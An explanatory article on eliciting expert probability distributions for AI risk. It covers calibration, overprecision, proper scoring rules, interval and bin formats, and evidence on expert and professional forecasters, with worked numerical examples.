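# Expert elicitation of probability distributions for AI risk, and how feedback changes their spread

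## What is an elicited probability distribution, and what makes one good?

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting a person to state a belief about an uncertain quantity as probabilities. Analysts use it where measurements are scarce, in fields from nuclear safety to terrorism studies, and increasingly to estimate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The person may give a best guess, an interval, or a full probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of values the quantity could take. A distribution is more useful than a best guess because it also shows how unsure the person is. This helps only if the stated uncertainty is about right, and many experiments have found that people's distributions are too narrow.

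### Why AI risk estimates lean on judgement

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) divides the evidence on AI risk into experiments and tests, historical records, and expert judgement. The tests are mostly benchmarks, standard sets of tasks on which developers score AI systems. A benchmark can show that a system can find flaws in software, but not how many criminals will use the system, whom they will attack or how well the targets defend themselves. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capabilities as sources of risk and test scores as inputs to a risk model, whose output should be in units of harm and likelihood.

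*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on experts to link AI capability to risk, on the grounds that the dynamics connecting them are too complex to map directly. The experts estimate each factor in the risk model at several levels of AI capability, giving a best guess and an interval.

Historical records help with estimating some risks but hardly help with others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), empirical evidence on harms such as AI-generated media is robust, while the evidence on risks from future capabilities consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Even where incidents are common, it is hard to tell what AI contributed. Estimating uplift, the change in risk that AI causes, requires a baseline, which is the level of risk when attackers have no useful help from AI. Jackson and colleagues expect such baselines to become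 harder to observe as attackers use AI in their operations in ways that outsiders cannot see.

They also see elicitation as partly a way to compensate for weak tests, and warn that relying on it heavily shifts the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgement. Experts with no data to start from struggle to give informed answers.

### From a best guess to a distribution

An example of an uncertain quantity is the ransomware losses that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center will report for 2026. Ransomware is malicious software that blocks access to a computer system until the victim pays. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists reported losses of $59.6 million for 2023, $12.5 million for 2024 and $32.3 million for 2025. Complaints rose each year, from 2,825 to 3,156 to 3,611, so the swings came from the size of the reported losses rather than the number of victims.

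Someone who has seen these figures might offer $30 million as a best guess for 2026. For a range that is 90% likely to contain the figure, the same person might say $7.5 million to $120 million. A full distribution, invented here for illustration, could look like this:

| Losses reported for 2026 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 10% | 10% |
| $10–20 million | 20% | 30% |
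| $20–40 million | 34% | 64% |
| $40–80 million | 24% | 88% |
| $80–160 million | 10% | 98% |
| Over $160 million | 2% | 100% |

A quantile is a value that the quantity falls below with a given probability. In this distribution, $20 million is the 30% quantile, and the best guess of $30 million is the 50% quantile, or median. The 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. "Best guess" is ambiguous, since some people will take it to mean the average, which is a little over $40 million in this lopsided distribution.

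A questioner can fix the probabilities and ask for quantiles, or fix the ranges and ask for probabilities. The choice may affect how wide the resulting distributions are. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) fixed the ranges in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In their survey, 272 experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each AI risk within their expertise.

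The quantity also needs an exact definition. The FBI notes that its ransomware loss figure is artificially low because it normally leaves out lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, and because some victims report no amount at all. An expert estimating what ransomware costs its victims should therefore give a much larger number than one estimating the figure the FBI will publish, and the two would seem to disagree only because they answered different questions.

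### Hit rate, calibration and overprecision

Testing the quality of 90% intervals requires many of them, because one in ten should miss even when they are well calibrated. The hit rate is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so well-calibrated 90% intervals have a hit rate of 90%. Overprecision, which means stating distributions that are too narrow for one's accuracy, is common and often large. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) note in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* that 90% intervals contain the truth as little as 50% of the time.

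Suppose a person gives twenty 90% intervals, and ten of them contain the truth. Assume also that the errors of the person's best guesses follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, and that each interval extends equally far on both sides of its best guess. Half of all normal errors lie within 0.674 standard deviations of zero (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely values scatter), so the person's intervals extend about 0.674 standard deviations each way. To contain 90% of the errors, they would have to extend 1.645 standard deviations each way, which is about 2.4 times as wide (1.645 / 0.674 = 2.44).

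Bad luck is an implausible explanation for this score, because a well-calibrated person would get ten or fewer out of twenty only about seven times in a million if the questions are independent. The size of the correction is much less certain. Ten hits out of twenty are compatible with a long-run hit rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%, which would call for intervals between 1.5 and 4.7 times as wide. The correction also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution. If very large errors are more common than that, the factor is bigger, and if the best guesses are all too low, widening the intervals fixes only part of the problem. For quantities such as losses, which can vary by multiples, it makes more sense to widen the intervals on a logarithmic scale. An interval of $15 million to $60 million, a factor of two either side of $30 million, would become roughly $5.5 million to $163 million.

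Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A person could reach a 90% hit rate on twenty questions by answering "between zero and a trillion dollars" to eighteen of them and giving intervals that are sure to miss for the other two. A good distribution is also informative, meaning that it rules out many possible values. If two people are equally well calibrated, the one with the narrower distributions is more useful.

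### How wide a distribution should be

Two kinds of uncertainty contribute to the proper width of a distribution. Aleatory uncertainty is variation in the outcomes themselves, such as the roll of two dice, and would remain even if one knew their distribution exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is a person's lack of knowledge. Soll and colleagues give the example of the year Mozart was born, which is fixed but unknown to many people. Most quantities in risk analysis involve both kinds, because outcomes vary and nobody is sure of their distribution.

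Business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals use email to trick firms into sending them money, shows how the two combine. Reported losses were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025, proportionally far steadier than ransomware losses. Suppose the yearly figure varies around a long-run average with a standard deviation of $150 million, close to what those three years suggest, and a forecaster's uncertainty about that average has a standard deviation of $200 million. If both are normal and independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add, so the forecast should have a standard deviation of $250 million. A 90% interval then extends about $410 million either side of the best guess. A forecaster who allows only for the yearly variation will extend it about $250 million each way, and over many such questions these intervals will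 contain the actual figure about 68% of the time.

A calibrated distribution must therefore be wider than the distribution of outcomes, unless the person giving it knows the outcome distribution perfectly. In experiments with everyday quantities, Soll and colleagues found that people's distributions were on average about as wide as the distribution of real outcomes. People knew they might be wrong about the location of that distribution but did not allow for this enough.

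A wide distribution can also be overprecise. In an illustration by the same authors, an imaginary judge estimates the finishing time of a random runner in the 2016 Boston Marathon and puts 38% on the range from five hours to just under six. Only 7.8% of the runners finished in that range, while 57.6% took between three and four hours. The judge's probabilities are more spread out than the real finishing times, but they are still badly overprecise because they are centred in the wrong place.

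### Spread and disagreement

Spread is the width of one person's distribution, while disagreement is the distance between different people's answers. Ten experts who all give $30 million with an interval of $7.5 million to $120 million have wide spread but don't disagree. Two experts whose intervals are $10–14 million and $80–110 million have narrow spread but disagree strongly, and at least one of them is overconfident.

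When an analyst averages experts' distributions, a change in how much the experts disagree can be mistaken for a change in how uncertain each one is, and vice versa. Suppose two experts each state a distribution with a standard deviation of $3 million, one centred on $20 million and the other on $28 million. The average of their distributions has a standard deviation of $5 million, because its variance is 9 from their individual spreads plus 16 from the distance between them. After a discussion, both move to $24 million and keep their original spread. The standard deviation of the average falls to $3 million, although each expert is as uncertain as before. Other feedback could change the individual spreads but not the disagreement. For example, if both experts were told that their past intervals were too narrow, they might widen their new ones while their medians stay $8 million apart.

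A published interval can also describe how far a panel's average might move with a different sample of experts. Saeri and colleagues, for example, report a mean probability of 21.5% that AI systems with dangerous capabilities will cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval would narrow if more experts took part, even if each was just as unsure and they disagreed just as much. The experts disagreed sharply about how much probability to put on catastrophic outcomes, which the average doesn't show.

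### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a penalty or a reward. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents it as a game against nature, in which a forecaster quotes a distribution, sees the outcome, and receives a penalty that depends on both. The rule is proper if forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they quote what they believe. It is strictly proper if they expect a higher penalty from every other answer.

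The best-known example is the quadratic score, or Brier score. For a binary event, the penalty is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists this score as strictly proper.

Take the event that reported ransomware losses for 2026 exceed $20 million, to which the distribution in the table gives 70%. If the person states a probability q, the expected penalty is

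0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The expected penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when the person gives the honest answer of 0.7. It rises to 0.25 if they report 0.9 or 0.5, and to 0.30 if they claim certainty. The rule rewards honesty because it squares the distance between q and the outcome. If the penalty were the plain distance, its expected value would be 0.7 − 0.4q, and the person would do best to claim certainty.

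The score also favours informative answers. If half the events in a set occur, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average penalty of 0.25. Another forecaster divides the same events into two equal groups and says 90% for one and 10% for the other. If the events in each group occur at those rates, this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has an average penalty of 0.09.

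The same idea extends to a full distribution by adding up, across all ranges, the squared differences between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for the range that contains the true value and 0 for the others. Soll and colleagues used a version of this to pay bonuses in their first experiment. They told participants that reporting their true beliefs would maximise their expected bonus, but did not give them the formula. Such payments remove a reason to misreport but cannot correct the beliefs themselves, so someone who is too certain will still report a distribution that is too narrow.

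### Forecasts of events that have never happened

Calculating hit rates and scores requires known outcomes. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred, and Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models. An unprecedented event has no observed frequency to compare with a probability, so the probability can only express a degree of belief. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated real-world frequencies.

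Years without a catastrophe can do little to show which of two estimates is more accurate. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%. If the chance is the same each year, the first estimate implies a 90% probability of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies 99%. Ten years without one would barely favour the lower estimate, although the two differ by a factor of ten.

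Real disagreements can be far larger. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood...*, describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza sets off a pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, which combines the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance of a biosecurity failure, yet they differed by a factor of more than ten million. There is no record of such pandemics that could show which estimate was closer.

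Evidence about how well people state uncertainty therefore has to come from questions with known answers, such as incomes and temperatures in particular cities, or from forecasts that can be checked soon, such as next year's reported losses. Applying this evidence to AI catastrophes assumes that people handle uncertainty in much the same way on both kinds of question. That assumption is safer when people do badly on the checkable questions than when they do well. If someone's 90% intervals miss half the time on familiar quantities, there is little reason to trust a narrow interval from them on an unfamiliar one. But good calibration on temperatures may owe a lot to long experience of weather, and nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes.

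## Does the way of asking change the spread people state?

Asking the same person about the same quantity in two ways can produce distributions of quite different widths. There are four main formats. The analyst can ask for a 90% interval outright, ask for its lower and upper bounds separately, ask for a range and then for the person's confidence in it, or divide the possible values into bins and ask for the probability of each. The last three usually produce intervals that contain the truth more often than a direct request does, but the best evidence on bins suggests that people don't feel less certain after using them.

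### One range or two bounds

The direct format is a single request for a range that the person is 90% sure contains the true value, such as the ransomware forecast of $7.5 million to $120 million. The question doesn't help the person work out how wide the range has to be, and many people don't seem to take the 90% literally. According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) asked people for 90% intervals on quantities such as the population of Spain. When they then asked the same people how often these intervals would be right, the answers were around 50%.

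With separate bounds, the analyst asks for one number that the true value has a 95% chance of exceeding and another that it has a 95% chance of falling below. The range between them is logically equivalent to a 90% interval requested as a single range, but people give different answers. Soll and Klayman (2004) compared the two formats for 80% intervals. Single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and ranges made from separate bounds 57%, according to *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay Matthew Mandelkern co-wrote. If the best guesses were equally accurate and their errors normally distributed, the ranges from separate bounds must have been about 1.5 times as wide as the single ranges. Hu and Simmons, in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, report Soll and Klayman's explanation that people who consider each bound separately search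 their knowledge twice and so recall more varied evidence.

The width of an interval can also be a poor measure of how sure the person who gave it is. In one of Hu and Simmons's experiments, American football fans could bet a small bonus on their own predictions. Fans who rated their confidence higher were more willing to bet (a correlation of 0.28), but the width of fans' 90% intervals was almost unrelated to betting (−0.05).

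### The four-step question

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, let experts choose their own confidence level. Each expert states:

1. the lowest realistic value;
2. the highest realistic value;
3. a best guess;
4. how confident they are that the range from lowest to highest contains the truth.

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, include this question in a full elicitation procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). They use words such as "plausible" and "realistic" to discourage useless limits like 0% and 100%. They ask for the extremes first so that experts consider the evidence for unusual values before a best guess can pull their other answers towards it. They usually restrict the stated confidence to between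 50% and 100%, because an expert who says 40% is saying that the truth probably lies outside the range, which experts rarely believe. For the probability of a single event, they leave out the fourth step, which asks for confidence, because it would ask for a probability about a probability.

As experts pick different confidence levels, the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level before comparing them. Hemming and colleagues do this by simple proportion. If B is the best guess, L the lowest value, U the highest, C the stated confidence and S the level wanted, then

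lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C.

Suppose an expert on ransomware gives a lowest value of $15 million, a highest value of $75 million and a best guess of $30 million, and is 60% confident that the range contains the true value. To convert this to a 90% interval, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower bound becomes 30 − 15 × 1.5 = $7.5 million and the upper bound becomes 30 + 45 × 1.5 = $97.5 million. If the lowest value had been $5 million, the formula would have given −$7.5 million, and the analyst would have set the lower bound to zero.

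The formula assumes that confidence grows in proportion to the interval's width, which is true of a flat distribution. In a bell-shaped one, each further gain in confidence takes more width than the last. If the expert's uncertainty is normally distributed, a 90% interval is 1.95 times as wide as a 60% interval, so stretching the 60% interval by 1.5 gives only a 79% interval. Stretching each side by 1.95 on a logarithmic scale, which suits losses better, gives about $7.7 million to $180 million.

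Hemming and colleagues use the formula mainly to let experts compare their answers on a graph, and they report that fitting curves instead makes little difference to the discussion. But in a risk model, an upper bound of $180 million instead of $97.5 million could matter a great deal. They also caution that the procedure yields a best guess and bounds, not a full distribution. It does not specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or a mode.

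Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-step question in three small studies. Groups of 21 and 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted infectious disease rates, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted marine invertebrate populations. Overall, the experts' 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time, which was still too low but clearly better than in earlier studies. In two of the studies, the researchers compared the four-step question with a three-step version that fixed the confidence level in advance. The four-step version reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 1.18), so its real advantage could be large or close to zero.

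Three later online experiments with non-specialists gave similar hit rates of 62% to 67% after linear rescaling to 80%. The crude rescaling formula is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. If people had given perfectly calibrated 50% intervals, the lowest confidence level allowed, and their errors were normally distributed, stretching these intervals to 80% would still have produced a hit rate of 72%. The experimenters also varied whether participants gave their best guess before or after the range. The order made no significant difference to the width of the range, the stated confidence or the hit rate, which weakens the case for asking about the extremes first.

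### Probabilities for bins

In the bin formats, the analyst divides the possible values into ranges, or bins, and people say how likely each one is. With SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates), they enter a percentage for each bin, often with sliders, and the total must come to 100%. With chips and bins, which some analysts call the roulette method, they distribute a fixed number of chips among the bins, so if there are 20 chips, each is worth 5%.

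The analyst then works out the quantiles. In the previous section's ransomware table, the lowest bin, under $10 million, holds 10% of the probability, so the 5% quantile lies somewhere inside it. If the analyst spreads the probability evenly within each bin, the 90% interval runs from $5 million to $136 million. This is a little wider than the $7.5 million to $120 million the same imaginary person gave directly, and the difference comes entirely from the analyst's assumption.

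Experiments found a larger gain from bins. In a doctoral dissertation testing SPIES, Haran had each participant use SPIES, direct 90% intervals, and separate estimates of the 5% and 95% quantiles. The SPIES intervals had significantly higher hit rates than either alternative. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) concluded that the method reduces overprecision and sometimes eliminates it.

Bins also help people describe variation they have just seen. In an online experiment, 619 people watched 100 numbers between 1 and 10 flash past in a minute and then predicted what a second draw of 100 would look like. Some built a histogram out of 100 virtual balls, while others stated averages, quantiles or ranges. The histograms were more accurate on ten measures. However, these participants had seen the distribution, so the uncertainty they had to express was mostly aleatory. The result doesn't show that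 bins help people allow for their ignorance about something they have never observed.

Experiments published by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) come closer to testing that. *Supplementary material 2*, which sets out the design, explains that researchers can compare answers to general-knowledge questions with the truth but can't know how uncertain each person ought to be. The experimenters therefore controlled what people knew by having 72 students, mostly of medicine, nursing and midwifery, run a simulated clinic. Each day a student treated between 6 and 13 patients with one of two pills and saw how many recovered. These observations let the experimenters calculate the correct distribution for the better pill's success rate in the whole population.

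The students then stated their own distributions, using both chips and bins and a method called bisection. In bisection, a person first names a value that the quantity is equally likely to be above or below, and then splits the lower and upper halves in the same way. The answers are the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. *Supplementary material 3* gives the average ratio of the stated standard deviation to the correct one, for which 1 would be perfect:

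| What the students saw | Bisection | Chips and bins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days, with a success rate that varied from day to day | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 25 days, with a constant success rate | 4.66 | 3.72 |

Over 25 days, a student saw about 240 patients take the better pill, enough to estimate its success rate with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A ratio of 4.66 therefore means that students stated a standard deviation of roughly 14 points. Chips and bins gave narrower distributions than bisection in both conditions, by 12% and 20%, but the format mattered far less than the evidence. Students were too certain when they had few and variable data and much too uncertain when they had plenty, as you would expect if they took too little account of how much data they had seen.

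When data were scarce, as they usually are in AI risk, chips and bins also did worse overall. The median Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions that is zero for a perfect match, was 2.10 for chips and bins and 1.26 for bisection. This is compatible with Haran's results, because Haran compared bins with direct intervals and estimates of extreme quantiles rather than bisection. Bisection mainly elicits the middle half of the distribution, and the NIHR researchers obtained the rest by fitting a curve to the students' quartiles and outer bounds.

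The same figures are evidence against correcting everyone's answers by a fixed factor. Multiplying the spread by 1.7 would correct the average bisection answer after 10 days but leave the average answer after 25 days nearly eight times too wide. The psychologist Jon Baron, whose comments appear in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), expects no mathematical fix to work consistently, though he thinks some psychological techniques might help a lot.

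### Do bins make people less certain?

Hu and Simmons suspected that bins widen intervals partly as a side effect of their layout. Someone shown eight bins may feel expected to put some probability in most of them, including those they consider impossible. A few percentage points at each end are enough to widen a 90% interval. Earlier researchers had compared intervals from bins with intervals that people stated directly, so they could not distinguish the layout's effect from a change in belief.

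To separate the two, Hu and Simmons ran ten experiments in which every group answered the same questions about confidence. They preregistered all ten, recording their plans before collecting the data. Participants predicted the results of football and basketball games, or other people's preferences, such as the percentage who prefer Thanksgiving to Christmas. A randomly chosen group then assigned probabilities to bins. Depending on the experiment, other groups gave a 90% interval, did another task or did nothing extra. Finally, everyone rated their confidence on a nine-point scale and gave the probability that their prediction was correct or close.

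Hu and Simmons expected that filling in bins would lower people's confidence, but it usually raised it. In the two basketball experiments, participants estimated the chance that their prediction was within five points of the team's score. Those who had filled in bins gave estimates about 5 percentage points higher than those who had only made a prediction. Nine experiments allowed 46 such comparisons on individual questions, and in the great majority, confidence was higher among people who had filled in bins. One experiment found no effect. Participants in every group were overconfident, so extra confidence made them more so. Yet in most of the experiments that allowed the comparison, the 90% intervals implied by the bins were wider than the ones people stated directly, as Haran, Moore and Morewedge had also found.

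The basketball experiments also bear on the suspicion about the layout. Some participants first ticked every bin that might contain the answer, then assigned probabilities on the next page. In the two experiments, 62% and 65% of them gave some probability to bins they had left unticked. Ticking bins without assigning probabilities had no significant effect on confidence, so Hu and Simmons conclude that assigning the probabilities reinforces people's beliefs. Most people put the bulk of the probability close to their own prediction, and seeing it there may convince them that they were right. They can still put a few percentage points in the outer bins, which widens the interval even as they become more confident.

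The unticked bins suggest, but don't prove, that the extra probability was insincere. Some participants may have reconsidered on the second page, or left a bin unticked because it seemed very unlikely rather than impossible. The results may not carry over to experts, since Hu and Simmons tested only online volunteers. The effect was small, and it shrank as people answered more questions.

In a risk model, stated probabilities should match frequencies, so bins that raise the hit rate are useful even when they leave people more convinced of their best guess. But if people put probability in the outer bins only because the bins are there, the width of the distribution will depend on how many outer bins the analyst has drawn.

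### How the analyst cuts the range

Partition dependence is the tendency of people's probabilities to shift with how the range is divided into bins. One explanation is that people start from an even split across the bins and then adjust too little.

Suppose someone believes there is a 2% chance of reported ransomware losses above $160 million, and their answers are a weighted average of their real beliefs (80%) and an even split across the bins (20%). With the six bins in the table, an even split gives each bin 16.7%, so their answer for the top bin is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 16.7% = 4.9%. If the analyst divides the top bin into three, there are eight bins, and an even split gives the three above $160 million a combined 37.5%. The person's stated probability of losses above $160 million rises to 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 37.5% = 9.1%, almost double, although their beliefs have not changed.

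Surveys about AI can run into the same problem. In Saeri and colleagues' survey, an even split across the five levels of harm would have put 20% on catastrophic harm, close to the experts' mean of 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities. This may be a coincidence, since the average for experts who disagree sharply could have taken almost any value. Giving another group of experts a different set of levels would test whether the format affected the answers.

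Haran varied both the range that the bins covered and their number, and again found an advantage for SPIES. So the higher hit rates don't seem to depend on one particular set of bins, but this is not evidence that people's probabilities stay the same when the bins change. The NIHR researchers instead asked each student first for values that the success rate was very unlikely to fall below or exceed, and then drew the bins between those limits. This keeps the analyst from suggesting a range, but if the student's limits are too close together, no arrangement of chips can correct the error.

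### Are narrow intervals a reasonable choice?

*The case for overconfidence is overstated* argues that people who give narrow intervals in experiments may be habitually trading some accuracy for a more useful answer. For example, saying that a guest will arrive between six and seven is more helpful than saying between noon and midnight, even though it is more likely to be wrong. On this view, low hit rates show that people and researchers understand the request differently, and reveal little about people's certainty.

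Several findings fit this explanation. Teigen and Jørgensen's participants did not believe that their own 90% intervals would be right 90% of the time. Soll and Klayman's participants gave intervals that contained the true value much more often when they stated each bound separately, with an explicit probability attached. In the discussion below the essay, *The case for overconfidence is overstated* also raises the problem that most of the studies don't reward people for stating honest intervals.

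If this explanation is right, overconfidence should disappear when people don't choose how wide a range to give. Hu and Simmons's football experiments test this, because the researchers decided what counted as a correct prediction. When participants picked the winners of games, they gave themselves a 68.9% chance of being right on average and were right 59.5% of the time. When they predicted a team's score, they put the chance of being within five points at 60.5%, but only 37.7% of the predictions were that close. A trade-off between accuracy and informativeness can't explain these gaps.

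Results from the four-step question are also hard to explain by a pure trade-off. The format lets experts who prefer a narrow, informative range give one and report low confidence in it, yet the experts in Speirs-Bridge and colleagues' studies were still overconfident.

The trade-off may therefore explain part of the overprecision in direct intervals, but not all of it. Anyone adjusting an expert's interval for overprecision needs to know which question the expert answered, because a correction based on the direct format would be too large for other formats. If errors are normally distributed, Soll and Klayman's figures imply that 80% intervals given as a single range would have to be 2.5 times as wide to be calibrated, and intervals made from separate bounds 1.6 times as wide.

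## Do experts state their uncertainty better than non-specialists?

Most experiments on probability intervals use students or online volunteers, whereas risk analysts usually question experts. Experts' best guesses about their own subjects tend to be closer to the truth than non-specialists' guesses, but their intervals can also be narrower. In a direct comparison, the two groups' intervals contained the truth about equally often. Most published results on AI forecasts give only best guesses, which can show whether forecasters expected too much or too little, but not whether their intervals were wide enough.

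### Two groups and two subjects

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Everyone gave 90% intervals for 40 quantities, half about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert in one subject and novice in the other. Participants had first read that about four of the 40 intervals should miss the true value. Because both groups answered as experts and as novices, differences in age or education can't easily explain the results.

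When the answer was a percentage, such as the share of students who came from San Diego, experts' intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%. The difference was not statistically significant. The midpoints of the experts' intervals were closer to the truth, which raises the share of intervals that contain it, but their intervals were also narrower, which lowers that share.

If the errors of the midpoints are normally distributed around zero, a hit rate of 41% means that the intervals extend 0.54 standard deviations each way, and one of 44% means 0.58, compared with the 1.645 needed for calibration. If the novices' errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the experts' 15 (figures invented for illustration), the novices' intervals must extend 10.8 points each way and the experts' 8.7. The middle rows of this table change one thing at a time:

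| | Standard deviation of errors | Interval extends each way | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20 | 10.8 | 41% |
| Experts' accuracy, novices' width | 15 | 10.8 | 53% |
| Novices' accuracy, experts' width | 20 | 8.7 | 34% |
| Experts | 15 | 8.7 | 44% |

To be calibrated, the novices would have to widen their intervals by 33 points on each side, and the experts by 25. Both groups' intervals are about a third as wide as they should be, but a calibrated expert's interval would still be narrower, and so more informative, than a calibrated novice's.

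Experts had a larger advantage over novices when the answer was an amount rather than a percentage. On these questions their midpoints were better and their intervals were no narrower, so their intervals contained the true value 43% of the time, compared with 36% for novices. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students didn't widen their intervals enough for the IT questions, where the true values averaged more than 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 on the university questions.

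Most of the earlier studies that McKenzie and colleagues review found that experts' intervals were much too narrow. Professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management gave 90% and 95% intervals about their own fields, and the hit rates (the share of intervals containing the true value) were typically 40% to 60%. In a study of exchange rates, professionals predicted better than amateurs, but the two groups' 90% intervals had similar hit rates, between 40% and 56%. Professional auditors did much better, with a hit rate of 93% for 98% intervals on account balances. However, the experimenters had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers, and there were no novices for comparison, so the training may explain the result.

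The students and IT professionals knew their subjects but did not regularly make such estimates. Many experts on AI risk are in the same position. A virologist may know a lot about growing viruses but never have had to estimate how many beginners could do it.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that experts may learn from feedback to be informative rather than calibrated. A client can see at once whether an interval is narrow enough to be useful, but needs the outcomes of many intervals to tell whether the expert is calibrated. Clients may also expect too much of experts. For the percentage questions, 136 other students predicted hit rates of 75% for experts and 48% for novices. Their prediction was nearly right for novices but 31 percentage points too high for experts.

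### People who forecast for a living

Professional economic forecasters repeatedly make the same kind of estimate and soon learn the outcomes. Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks them to assign probabilities to ranges of values for quantities such as inflation and economic growth. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, a University of California, Berkeley study, covers 16,559 forecasts made since 1968. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports that the forecasters were 53% confident in their accuracy but correct only 23% of the time, and that when they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

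*Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) reports that the Berkeley researchers found little evidence of optimistic bias. Optimism therefore doesn't explain the misses, which suggests that the forecasts had too little spread. But forecasts can be off-centre for other reasons, such as a recession that almost nobody foresaw.

The results are more mixed in *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), where the economist Marco Del Negro uses forecasts of growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022. He divides the square of each forecast error by the variance of the forecaster's stated distribution. This ratio averages 1 if forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly. It averaged between 2 and 4 for forecasts one to two years ahead, which indicates overconfidence. For forecasts less than a year ahead, it was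 below 1, so forecasters were, if anything, too uncertain.

Ratios of 2 to 4 mean that the stated standard deviations were too small by a factor of 1.4 to 2. If the errors are normal, 90% intervals from such distributions would contain the truth 59% to 76% of the time. But the estimates are imprecise, and the evidence of overprecision is statistically clear for growth only at horizons of more than six quarters. For inflation, it isn't clear at any horizon.

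The ratio also can't distinguish bias from too little spread, because the average squared error is the variance of the errors plus the square of their average. A ratio of 2 could come from an unbiased forecaster whose stated variance is half the variance of their errors, or from one whose stated variance matches the variance of their errors but whose forecasts are one standard deviation too high on average.

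The two analyses can both be right about short horizons because they measure different things. A forecaster can put far too much probability on a favourite bin and still have a large variance. Similarly, Hu and Simmons's volunteers had both wider intervals and more confidence when they used bins.

Del Negro also found that forecasters differ greatly in how wide their distributions are, and that those who give narrow distributions tend to keep doing so. When forecasting next year's growth, some gave distributions with standard deviations below one percentage point in most years, while others often exceeded two. The choice of forecasters can therefore affect the average spread more than a change in economic conditions does.

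*Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) attributes biases in the same survey to forecasters' excessive trust in information that only they have. This could help explain why knowledge fails to improve calibration, since experts have more private information to overrate than novices do.

The survey can show that practice and regular feedback don't guarantee calibration, but it can't show whether professionals are better calibrated than the public, because no amateurs answered it. The Irish Times assumes that ordinary investors would have a much bigger gap between confidence and accuracy. The results of McKenzie and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since novices who know less may also give wider intervals.

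### Forecasts of AI progress

If a forecaster's medians are well centred, about half of the outcomes should fall above them. Comparing medians with outcomes can therefore show whether the forecasts were systematically too high or too low, but checking their spread requires intervals or probabilities. The comparison is also weaker evidence than the number of questions suggests, because faster AI progress raises scores on most benchmarks at once. Ten underestimates may come from a single mistake about the pace of progress.

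One of the few sources of probabilities is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on particular risks and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a summary by the organisation behind the tournament, covers the 38 of 172 questions with known outcomes. On four of the AI questions, the two groups gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

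| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Progress was faster than expected on all four, so both groups' forecasts were centred too low. The superforecasters also seem to have allowed too little for surprises. If someone gives a gold-level result by 2025 only a 2.3% chance, their 90% interval for its date begins after 2025, so the actual date falls outside it. With the experts' 8.6%, the actual date falls just inside. But these are group figures, so they are weak evidence about the spread of each forecaster's distribution.

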